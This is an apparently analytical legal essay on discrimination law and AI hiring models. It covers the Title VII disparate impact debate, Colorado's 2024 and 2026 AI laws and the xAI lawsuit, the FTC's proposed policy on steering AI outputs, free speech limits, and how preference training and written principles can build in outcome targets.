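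The premise is much weaker without this step. Suppose an employer responds to the 150–50 split by no longer using employment gaps in its model, because they don't predict performance. If that isn't discrimination, employers have a lawful way to respond to a disparity, and Title VII doesn't force them to discriminate. *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting test scores already forbid many of the cruder responses. The office is right that some employers will use those anyway, but it doesn't estimate how many, and *Ricci* is a single case, which the employer lost.

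### Three corrections to Title VII

When a statute raises serious constitutional doubts, courts and the executive branch look for another reasonable reading that avoids them. Under the office's proposed reading, disparate impact would create liability only where the circumstances point strongly to intentional discrimination. The office reaches this reading, which resembles the Supreme Court's reading of the Voting Rights Act in *Callais*, by changing all three steps of the Title VII test.

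To establish business necessity, an employer would only have to show that its practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The office would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Under the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact generally needs a study showing that the process is valid. The office counted 19 to 34 "essential" documentation requirements for such a study, depending on its type.

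The employer in the running example could pass either test, because 80% of its offers go to people who would do the job well. The two tests can give different results for an unproven product. Suppose an employer buys a timed online game that selects group B at half the rate of group A, and neither the vendor nor the employer has checked whether scores predict performance. The Guidelines would require the employer to find out. Under the office's reading, a court would probably presume that the game is job-related because it is an aptitude test.

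**Causation.** The plaintiff would have to show that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or another of the employer's practices. She would have to state facts supporting this in her first filing, before she can demand the employer's records. That is a serious obstacle for someone who knows only that a model rejected her. If group B scores lower because its members went to worse schools, the employer could also argue that the schools caused the gap.

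The office doesn't discuss Title VII's exception for processes whose elements nobody can separate, which could help her.

**An equally effective alternative.** The plaintiff would have to prove that another practice produces a smaller disparity and serves the employer's purpose just as well, taking cost into account. The office reasons that an employer who refuses an alternative with no drawbacks may well have wanted the disparity. If the alternative is worse or more expensive, the employer more likely refused it for that reason. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

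The office's reading would defeat most claims based on a less discriminatory algorithm. When chance could explain a small difference in accuracy, as with the 83.7% and 84.0% models, a court might consider the two models equally effective. But under the office's reading, that uncertainty is a reason to rule for the employer.

The opinion also leaves an employer in an awkward position when two models are equally good. If it rejects the one with the smaller gap, a court may infer that it wanted to exclude group B. If it adopts that model because of the smaller gap, it has made a neutral choice to alter the racial balance, which the office calls discrimination against group A. The office doesn't explain how an employer that has seen both gaps should choose.

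### What the opinion does not bind

The EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines within weeks of the opinion. Courts don't have to follow the opinion, however, and rejected applicants can still bring disparate impact suits themselves. The office cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* to argue that the best reading of the statute overrides the EEOC's reading. But under *Loper Bright* judges decide which reading is best, so the office has to persuade them of its own reading too.

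The office said it was not addressing age discrimination. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute in 2005, and governments don't need a compelling interest to classify people by age. Some of the applicants suing Workday over its screening tools bring such age claims, so the most closely watched AI hiring case could continue even under the office's theory.

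The law is less certain for sex. The three corrections would apply to every trait in Title VII, but the constitutional argument for them is mostly about race. Courts review sex classifications less strictly than racial ones, so the danger that supposedly requires a narrower reading is smaller in a sex discrimination case.

Parts of the opinion are unfavorable to employers. The office thinks that members of a majority can also bring disparate impact claims, and that wanting racial diversity is not a defense. If an employer overshoots its target and makes 105 offers to A and 95 to B, the selection rates are 17.5% and 23.75%, a ratio of 0.74. Applicants in A would then have initial evidence for a claim. The office also lists arguments against *Weber* and *Johnson*, the two decisions that allowed voluntary affirmative action plans, but it doesn't claim that the Court has overruled them.

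### Replies from *Griggs* and the 1991 Act

*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with the office's reading. The office would now presume that diploma and aptitude test requirements like the power company's are job-related, and the company's hope of improving its workforce sounds like a rational business purpose. But the company lost, even though the disparity came from an outside factor, segregated schools.

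The office replies that discriminatory intent was a real possibility in *Griggs*. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts justify some distrust of the company, but Chief Justice Burger gave a different reason for the decision. He accepted the lower court's finding of no discriminatory intent and wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply their motivation.

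The 1991 amendments to Title VII create further problems for the office:

- A presumption that practices are job-related moves much of the employer's burden of proof back to the plaintiff, which is close to the part of *Wards Cove* that Congress reversed.
- The office relies on *Wards Cove* for the words "equally effective" and adds them in brackets when it quotes the statute, although Congress tied this step to the law before that decision.
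- Congress provided that a rule against hiring users of illegal drugs is unlawful only if the employer adopts or applies it with intent to discriminate. That exception would have little purpose if every disparate impact claim already depended on likely intent.

*Callais* is the office's best answer, because the Supreme Court there narrowed a results test that Congress had adopted to replace an intent test. The office quotes Justice Kagan's dissent to confirm what the new test requires. The Court might narrow Title VII in the same way, although Congress used a broader power to regulate private employers than it used for voting.

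Defenders of disparate impact liability also face a risk if they win the argument about the text. The office's method works only if the statute can reasonably be read in the narrower way. If judges decide that it can't but share Scalia's concern, they would have to consider striking down the provision.

### Colorado's 2024 law

Title VII lets states pass their own employment discrimination laws, as long as those laws don't require or permit anything Title VII forbids. Colorado couldn't, for example, order employers to use a separate cutoff for each racial group. A duty to guard against unfair results is a harder case, and Colorado adopted one in Senate Bill 24-205. *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (Mekelburg, 2026) described the bill as the first state law of its kind.

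The law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or an apartment. Both developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Most deployers also had to run a risk-management program, assess each system at least once a year, and tell the state attorney general if they discovered a system had caused such discrimination. A company that met the law's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care.

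The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected trait. The listed traits included race, sex, religion, age and disability, as well as some that laws protect less often, such as limited proficiency in English. The definition excluded some activities, including the use of a system solely for a company's own discrimination testing, or solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

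These duties never took effect because the legislature postponed their start from February to June 30, 2026, and then replaced the law before that date.

### The suit by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six claims under the Constitution's free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection provisions. On free speech, xAI argued that the law would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking for the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. On equal protection, it argued that the diversity exemption wrote discrimination into the law.

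The federal government joined the suit on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it intervene in an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public, and Colorado didn't object. The Justice Department claimed that the duty of care compelled companies to discriminate and that the exemption authorized them to.

In its first claim, the department applied Scalia's argument to AI. Companies had to monitor their systems' results, assess the risk of unlawful discrimination and correct problems, even if no court had found anything unlawful. The department argued that because disparities always turn up, companies would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In the hiring example, the employer sees the 150–50 split, fears the attorney general and recalibrates its model to 120–80,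 so thirty people in group A lose offers because of a state law.

### Did the law treat every gap as discrimination?

This argument depends heavily on the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition. If every difference in selection rates counted as algorithmic discrimination, the word would add nothing. It makes more sense to read it as referring to what other laws forbid. On that reading, the 150–50 split would have been algorithmic discrimination only if it broke one of those laws, for instance because the employer couldn't show that its model was job-related or had refused a suitable alternative.

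The word also applied to differential treatment. If the employer had set a cutoff of 73 for group A and 64 for group B, it would have treated the two groups differently in a way that Title VII forbids. Unless the exemption covered it, the employer would have violated the Colorado law by doing what the Justice Department said that law required.

The department's argument about uncertainty is stronger. The law didn't define "unlawful" or say whether business necessity was a defense. The term's meaning was especially unclear for traits such as limited English, which many discrimination laws don't list. The duty also covered risks, and an employer can't be sure in advance that a judge will find its model job-related. A cautious employer might have shifted some job offers between groups to be safe.

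But the employer could have taken care in other ways, such as checking whether its scores predicted performance, removing inputs that didn't help, and recording its reasons for keeping the rest. A duty of reasonable care normally requires sensible precautions rather than a particular result, and the law set no ratio that companies had to reach. The law never took effect, so there is no evidence of how employers would have responded. The claim that the statute required discrimination therefore looks weak, and the prediction that it would have led to discrimination in practice looks unproven.

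Colorado hasn't told a court how it interprets the law. Its answer was due on June 12, but the court suspended all deadlines in April. Mekelburg reported that the attorney general's office declined to comment when the federal government joined the suit.

### What the diversity exemption allowed

The exemption was more vulnerable, though it was narrower than a summary may suggest. It covered AI for increasing diversity only when a company used the system solely to expand a pool, most plainly in recruitment. An employer might use AI to find 200 more potential applicants from group B and invite them to apply. The model would still score everyone in the same way, and under *Duffy v. Wolle* the extra competition for people in group A isn't a legal harm.

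The word "participant" makes the exemption less clear. The participants in a training program are the people who got in, so a company could argue that the exemption let it favor group B when choosing them. If a court accepted that reading, the state would have banned discrimination but excused some of it when it helped certain groups. "Historical discrimination" also sounds like the general discrimination in society that, under *Callais*, a government may not use race to remedy.

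Even on the broad reading, Colorado could excuse companies only from its own law, so a private employer that reserved places in a training program by race would still have had to justify doing so under Title VII. The state could also have argued that a court should strike down only the exemption and leave the duty of care in place.

### The replacement law

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) describes it as decidedly narrower. The new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, and relies mainly on notices and records.

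| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Checks for group effects | Part of deployers' regular assessments | No requirement |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
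| Enforcement of the AI rules | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Under the new law, an employer that uses a model to influence hiring must tell applicants so. If it rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the model played. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong facts about them, though not their score, and request a review by a person with authority to change the decision. All rejected applicants have these rights, whatever group they belong to, and the employer doesn't have to calculate a selection rate.

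Plaintiffs bring discrimination claims under the state's older laws. Under the new act, both developers and deployers may be liable in these cases, and courts should divide fault between them. A developer is responsible only if the deployer used the model as the developer intended or advertised. The act also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. A vendor that sells a hiring model with a built-in group penalty therefore can't make its customers pay for the vendor's share of the fault.

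The record-keeping rules may matter to applicants in either group. Developers must notify deployers of updates likely to change a model's results, and both must keep relevant records for at least three years. Those records can include version numbers, logs of changes and notes on steps taken to reduce risk. If an employer switches from the 150–50 model to the 120–80 model, a rejected applicant in A may be able to learn when the switch happened and which version scored her. She would need that information for the test Bent proposed, which compares the results with the constraint on and off. An applicant in B could use similar records to show that the employer had a version with a smaller disparity and abandoned it.

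Colorado still regulates group effects directly in insurance. A separate statute forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. A disproportionately bad outcome for a protected group counts as unfair discrimination if it goes beyond what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain. This is much closer to a disparate impact rule with a business justification than to an outcome target.

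California takes a different approach in privacy rules that also start on January 1. The rules apply to systems that make significant decisions without real human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. One exception covers tools that solely assess someone's ability to do a job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants the exception has a reason to test its model, but the discrimination condition again depends on what is unlawful, not on a fixed ratio.

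### Where the suit and the rules stand

Colorado may not be able to enforce the new law when it takes effect in January. On April 27 the court approved a pause that the parties had agreed on. The order bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations of SB 24-205, or of any replacement that the legislature enacted in the same session. It covers conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request.

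The order appears to cover SB 26-189 because the bill is a replacement from the same session, and the order doesn't limit its protection to xAI. The docket showed no such request by November 16. Its only entries after April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal in October. Unless the court changes the order, the state probably won't take enforcement action against a company for failing to give the required notice in early January. The order doesn't stop a rejected applicant from suing under Colorado's older discrimination law.

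The state's rules are also coming later than businesses wanted. The attorney general must adopt them by January 1. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026), his office proposed a first version on August 11 and scheduled a public hearing for October 26. An interim draft followed on October 6. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this promise wouldn't bind future enforcement decisions. The privacy organization EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules instead.

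If the attorney general adopts the rules at the end of December, xAI's request will be due in late January. xAI will need different arguments because the duty of care and the diversity exemption are gone. The new act also excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or sets them up for important decisions about people and the terms of use prohibit relying on them for those decisions, so xAI may have trouble showing that the act affects Grok. The Justice Department would face a similar problem, since the remaining discrimination rules are Colorado's ordinary ones and apply whether or not an employer uses AI. If the suit ends for these reasons, no court will have decided whether a state may require developers to take reasonable care against discriminatory results.

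## Can steering outputs away from what the data predict be deceptive?

Consumer protection law adds another process-based constraint, which protects the people who use a model rather than the people it scores. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that complies with every discrimination statute can still violate Section 5 by misdescribing its product.

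On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which a company that distorts a model's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives could be deceiving its customers. The proposal came out of the federal campaign against state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, and that December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to limit them by other means. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, by former FTC adviser Moriarty (2026), quotes the order's instruction that the FTC explain within 90 days when its ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

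The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months. Its commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and took public comments until July 31. On August 31 the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

### From marketing claims to deception

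Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, set out the three things the FTC must show in a deception case:

1. The company made a representation, left something out or followed some practice.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC doesn't have to find a particular person who was fooled.

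The draft relies on marketing to establish the first element. OpenAI writes that it is working to make its systems "more useful and reliable", Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI sells Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC reads such statements as a promise, partly implied, that the system aims to give the best answer it can. A user who believes the promise is misled if the developer has secretly trained the model to put another goal first. The deception is material because the user may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised or act on worse advice. In one of the FTC's examples, a company trains its model to answer factual questions in a way that corrects what the company sees as "historical injustices".

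Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) says the draft policy would leave alone blocks on illegal content, measures against cyberattacks, and wrong answers caused by technical limits. But the draft doesn't define where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

A company can avoid liability by telling users about its other goal. The notice has to be more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from what users would expect, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough. The company's motive doesn't matter. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that a developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a state discrimination law without telling users couldn't use compliance with that law as a defense.

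### A hiring model with a hidden penalty

The theory is easiest to apply to a product whose performance can be measured. Suppose a vendor advertises that its hiring model ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the work, but it has trained the model with a penalty on the gap between groups A and B without telling the employers who buy it. In effect, the scores include a bonus for resembling group B.

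In the 1,000-applicant example, the penalty leaves an employer with six fewer good hires out of 200. Some employers wouldn't care much about that, but nearly all would want to know that the vendor had exposed them to disparate treatment claims from the 30 people in A who lost offers. The omission is therefore probably material even if the loss of accuracy is small. The FTC would have a weaker case if the vendor had only picked the less disparate of two ordinary models with nearly the same accuracy, since both models rank people by predicted performance.

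The vendor can fix the problem by changing its advertisement. But if the new brochure explains that the model moves offers toward group B, which somewhat lowers predicted performance, a rejected applicant in group A could use that brochure to prove disparate treatment. The vendor avoids this conflict if it has only removed a factor that doesn't predict performance, because its original claim is still true.

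This rule does little for the applicant. She didn't choose the model, and the vendor usually promised her nothing. If the vendor discloses the penalty to employers, it may have satisfied Section 5 even though she lost the job offer.

### What "accurate" can mean

The FTC's draft is mainly about chatbots, whose accuracy is much harder to define. The most detailed objection comes from three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They accept that accuracy is a clear idea for a model that diagnoses disease from labeled scans, but less clear for one that judges job applications. They think it makes no sense as a description of everything a language model does, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's ranking is "accurate" overall.

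A language model begins as a program that predicts the next word in a text. In its first stage of training, the developer searches for the model with the lowest value of:

loss = −average of log P(next word, given the words before it)

Training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the patterns in the training text, whether or not those patterns match the world. Suppose women are 10% of the surgeons in that text and 25% of real surgeons, and users ask the model for short stories about a surgeon. The developer can leave the model as it is or train it toward an outcome target.

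| Women among the surgeons in the stories | Distance from the training text | Distance from real surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no adjustment) | 0 points | 15 points |
| 25% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 points | 25 points |

Moving from 10% to 25% steers the model away from what its data predict, but its stories, taken together, then reflect the world more accurately. Moving on to 50% makes them less accurate than they were at 10%. No single story is false at any of these settings, because the surgeons are invented. A user who asked for a story got one, so she has a complaint only if the company told her something untrue about how it chooses the characters.

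A factual question is different. If a user asks what share of surgeons are women, the correct answer is 25%, and a developer who trained the model to answer 50% would be making it give a false answer.

The three groups also argue that developers can't leave a model as the data made it. After the first stage of training, a model often doesn't know when to stop writing and is poor at answering questions. Developers fix this with further training, often by collecting people's preferences between answers, and every version of that process reflects somebody's judgment. So the FTC has no neutral original to send developers back to, much as Kim doubted that a hiring model has one correct unadjusted version. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) likewise told the FTC that models are not inherently unbiased. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination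 Laws* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center objects to the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. In the hiring example, that assumption fails if managers underrated group B.

These are good reasons not to treat the raw model as the truth, but they do less to weaken the FTC's legal theory. Deception law compares a product with what the seller said about it, so it can apply to a developer that lies about which choices it made, even if it had to make some and no neutral version of the model exists.

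### Is the fault in the value or in hiding it?

That is the FTC's best reply to its critics. Moriarty, who is otherwise scathing about the draft, reads its legal analysis as covering statements about models, not statements by models. On that reading, a company may give a chatbot any politics it likes, as long as the company doesn't claim or imply the opposite. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, criticizes other parts of the draft but agrees that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know when it pursues goals they wouldn't expect.

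Hardly any developer explicitly claims that its model has no political slant. Under the draft, however, general marketing and the purpose of AI tools can imply that claim, so a developer that says nothing about its values may already be at fault. In a case about International Harvester tractors, FTC staff similarly argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners rejected that argument, saying that treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the idea of deception almost without limit. They relied instead on the separate ban on unfair practices.

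Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), lawyers at the think tank TechFreedom, add in *Comments of TechFreedom* that much of the marketing is too vague to be false. They compare it to an old encyclopedia's promise of "scholarly impartiality" and Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox's slogan in 2004 because he saw no way to judge it without judging the news itself. In 2020 a federal appeals court dismissed a similar claim against YouTube. It called YouTube's talk of giving everyone a voice puffery, meaning boasts that nobody can measure.

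Courts do hold sellers to specific claims, even about books. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), the FTC sued the publisher of a guide that promised to reverse type 2 diabetes. The judge wouldn't assess the guide's medical advice but found two actionable misrepresentations in the advertising. The publisher claimed that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was about diet, and that it was scientifically proven, although there was no evidence of any test.

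Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. Their argument is convincing for a word like "truth-seeking" but not for a claim about how a model was designed. Suppose a company advertises that it never adjusts answers to balance men and women, but its training code contains a penalty that does so. The FTC could use the code to prove the claim false without deciding which answers were right. It could disprove the hiring vendor's claim in the same way, because the code shows that the model doesn't rank people by predicted performance alone.

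For a general chatbot, the FTC would also need evidence of what users expect. The draft cites a magazine column about an Anthropic report, in which 8.7% of users checked the facts and claims that mattered, and infers that more than 90% accept answers without checking. Szóka and colleagues reply that people may skip the check because they are busy or lazy. Even if most users trust the answers, they may not expect a model to reproduce the proportions in its training text. A survey could settle the question fairly cheaply, but the draft doesn't cite one.

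### Authority and viewpoint

Free Press, a media policy group, accepts that the FTC may pursue false claims about what an AI product can do. The agency has pursued DoNotPay for saying its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and another company for overstating how well its facial recognition worked. But Jindia and colleagues argue that the FTC has neither the expertise nor the legal authority to decide whether "ideological" content is truthful.

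They also call the draft viewpoint discrimination, meaning government action against speech because of the opinion it expresses, which the Constitution almost never permits. The FTC can respond that its rule is worded neutrally, so a company that secretly trained its model toward conservative answers, or toward its advertisers' products, would be just as liable. But the draft's examples all come from one political side. It warns about "so-called 'equity'" and about correcting historical injustices, and it exists because of an order aimed at state laws such as Colorado's. A court that looks for the government's motive will find much evidence there, although the FTC could remove some of it by adding examples from the other side.

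Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later FTC could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines. They also worry about the effect on companies that never face a lawsuit. The Supreme Court has held that informal threats from a government body can suppress speech even without legal force. A developer that can't tell what counts as steering may drop any adjustment that might draw attention. For example, an employer's vendor might abandon a lawful search for less discriminatory models.

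Before he became FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson raised free-speech objections to this kind of case. He dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, saying the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint isn't public, so it is hard to say how far his position has changed.

### Does the ban on deception override state law?

The FTC argues that a state can't require a company to deceive people, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. It adds in a footnote to the draft that Colorado's 2026 replacement law raises many of the same concerns as the original.

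The FTC Act doesn't mention overriding state law, so the argument depends on an implied conflict. One kind of conflict exists when a company can't obey both laws. As Moriarty observes, a developer can obey both here by adjusting its model to satisfy the state and telling its users that it has done so, which is the FTC's own remedy.

The other kind exists when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. Courts have narrowed that doctrine, and Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The doctrine also doesn't fit this situation well, because a state law that leads developers to adjust outputs doesn't stop them from being honest about the adjustment. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC hasn't identified any state law that requires deception.

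The privacy group EPIC makes a more basic objection in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). It argues that only Congress can displace the state laws, that Congress has repeatedly failed to do so, and that an agency can't get the same result with a policy statement. Such statements don't bind courts, and under *Loper Bright* neither does the FTC's reading of Section 5. But EPIC goes too far when it says that complying with a state AI law can't violate Section 5. Complying isn't deceptive by itself, but a company that complied and then advertised its model as unadjusted would mislead its customers. The FTC may sue that company without overriding any state law.

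### How free speech limits both sides

The First Amendment limits both states that want developers to steer outputs and federal agencies that want to punish them for it. The main recent precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on the laws, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and ranks other people's posts. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a slant against conservatives, and the Court replied that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".

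Choosing what a chatbot will write looks a lot like choosing which posts to show, so developers have a good argument that *Moody* protects them. The Court hasn't decided this, and the ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not. A hiring score is probably not protected. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because hiring by sex was itself illegal. A state that forbids employers to use discriminatory scores is likewise regulating hiring, even though a score conveys information.

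A state would have much more trouble requiring that half of the surgeons in a chatbot's stories be women, or that the chatbot take the state's side on racial justice (as xAI said Colorado's 2024 law would require). For the same reason, the FTC can't order the developer to return to stories in which one in ten surgeons is a woman. The Cato Institute (2026) recognized both problems, welcoming the draft's attention to free speech under state laws and urging the FTC to be restrained about its own powers.

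The FTC would answer that it is only ordering companies to describe their models honestly, not to change them. But the First Amendment also restricts compelled speech, including required disclosures. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) made an exception that lets the government require businesses to state "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to extend that exception to notices about abortion.

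The wording of the notice would therefore matter a lot. An engineer could check a notice that "this model's training raised the share of women among fictional surgeons to about half", although a developer might still object that the subject is controversial. A notice that the model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would force the developer to adopt the government's opinion of its work. The draft is closer to the second kind, because its disclaimer is meant to dispel the idea that the system is designed to give "the best answer possible". A developer that trains its model to make half of its fictional surgeons women presumably thinks this improves the answers.

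Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would rather have developers publish facts that already exist, such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some openness about these prompts. Publishing the system prompt would reveal an instruction to vary the sex of fictional characters, but not a penalty applied during training. For outcome targets, a summary of how the developer trained the model would therefore be more useful.

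### What the government asks for when it buys a model

The government has more freedom as a customer. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It was partly a response to an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order sets two principles:

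- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". The vendor may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

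The ideas criticized in the order include systemic racism and unconscious bias. Szóka and colleagues quote a contract clause, proposed in June 2026, that would apply the order's two principles to federal technology purchases.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget sent agencies a memo on applying the principles. Under the memo, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how it built and tested the model, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad outputs. It doesn't have to prove that the model is neutral. Agencies can ask for more, including details of later training, system prompts and tests for bias. The order itself also relies on disclosure, since it lets vendors be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt.

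A vendor whose model makes half of its fictional surgeons women would have to consider whether that target is an "ideological judgment". The order doesn't give a test for this, so the safest course is to tell the agency about the target. These rules wouldn't cover the hiring model in the 1,000-applicant example because it isn't a language model, but they could cover a résumé screener built on one.

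Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the government may well be entitled to set such terms for its own purchases, but they object to imposing the same ideas on everyone else through the FTC. It is hard to confine the terms to government purchases, because a vendor may sell one model to both agencies and the public, and the proposed clause covers how the vendor develops it. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require American groups receiving its AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that condition controlled what they said outside the program. A vendor could make a similar argument if an agency demanded changes to the version sold to the public, but its argument would be much weaker if it could give the agency a separate version.

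A vendor that signs the clause commits to neutrality, so the clause might also give the FTC the explicit promise that most marketing lacks. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC couldn't rely on such a promise in a deception case. The agency normally presumes that an explicit claim matters to consumers because the company chose to advertise it, but a vendor that makes the claim to qualify for a federal contract hasn't made that choice.

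## Do preference training, written principles and output rules raise the same problem?

Developers shape the outputs of chatbots and image generators by training them on people's preferences or written principles, adding standing instructions, or editing the numbers inside the model. All of these are value steering, which means any training, instruction or editing meant to make a model's outputs follow chosen values.

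Most value steering doesn't raise discrimination law issues, because most of a model's answers aren't used to make decisions about people. But an employer can ask a language model whom to interview. The legal question then depends on whether someone lost an opportunity, whether their race or sex changed the result, who made the decision, and what the developer told the people relying on the model. No American court has decided whether preference training, written principles or output rules are disparate treatment, so lawyers must reason from cases about exams, admissions and simpler software.

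### A rule for each answer or a goal for the total

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. In the usual version, the developer looks for the model that maximizes:

average reward − β × distance from the original model

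The weight β limits how far the model drifts from what it learned earlier. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so the target is an unwritten rule that applies to each output. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this method implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise.

Suppose the model answers yes or no to each of the 1,000 applicants and starts from the 150–50 split. The developer adds a group penalty:

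average reward − β × distance from the original model − λ × (yes rate in A − yes rate in B)²

Nobody can calculate the last term from a single answer, but it changes the reward for each one. With λ at 0.4 and a gap of 12.5 points, one more yes in group A lowers the reward by about 0.17 points, while one more yes in group B raises it by 0.25. At 120–80, both changes are zero. During training, a goal for the totals therefore works as a bonus that depends on each person's group, so it looks more like Michigan's 20 points than the formula suggests. A language model can easily get this bonus because names, colleges and clubs on a résumé often reveal the group.

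Training on written principles replaces many of the human comparisons. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticizes and revises its own answers using a principle. A model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better. A system prompt involves no training.

Whether a written principle or an output rule sets an outcome target depends on its wording. A tester can check whether a model follows "don't take an applicant's sex into account" by changing the name on a single résumé. "Show women in half of your pictures of surgeons" is an outcome target. A model usually draws each picture without knowing what it drew for other users, so it has to apply the target as a 50% chance of showing a woman in each picture.

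| Method | What the developer supplies | Usual target | How it becomes an outcome target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | People's comparisons of answers | A score for each answer | Add a penalty on group totals |
| Written principles | A list of principles | A rule for each answer | Include a principle that names a share |
| System prompt | Instructions for every conversation | A rule for each answer | Include an instruction that names a share |
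| Internal editing | Examples labelled by trait | The same operation on every input | Adjust the edit until the totals match |

### Pictures of people who don't exist

In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 so that its pictures of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population, which is an outcome target. The change applied when a user asked for someone, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender. Afterwards, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure measures what users noticed, not how close the pictures came to the target. The choice of population also matters, because about half the world's people are women but far fewer than half of firefighters are.

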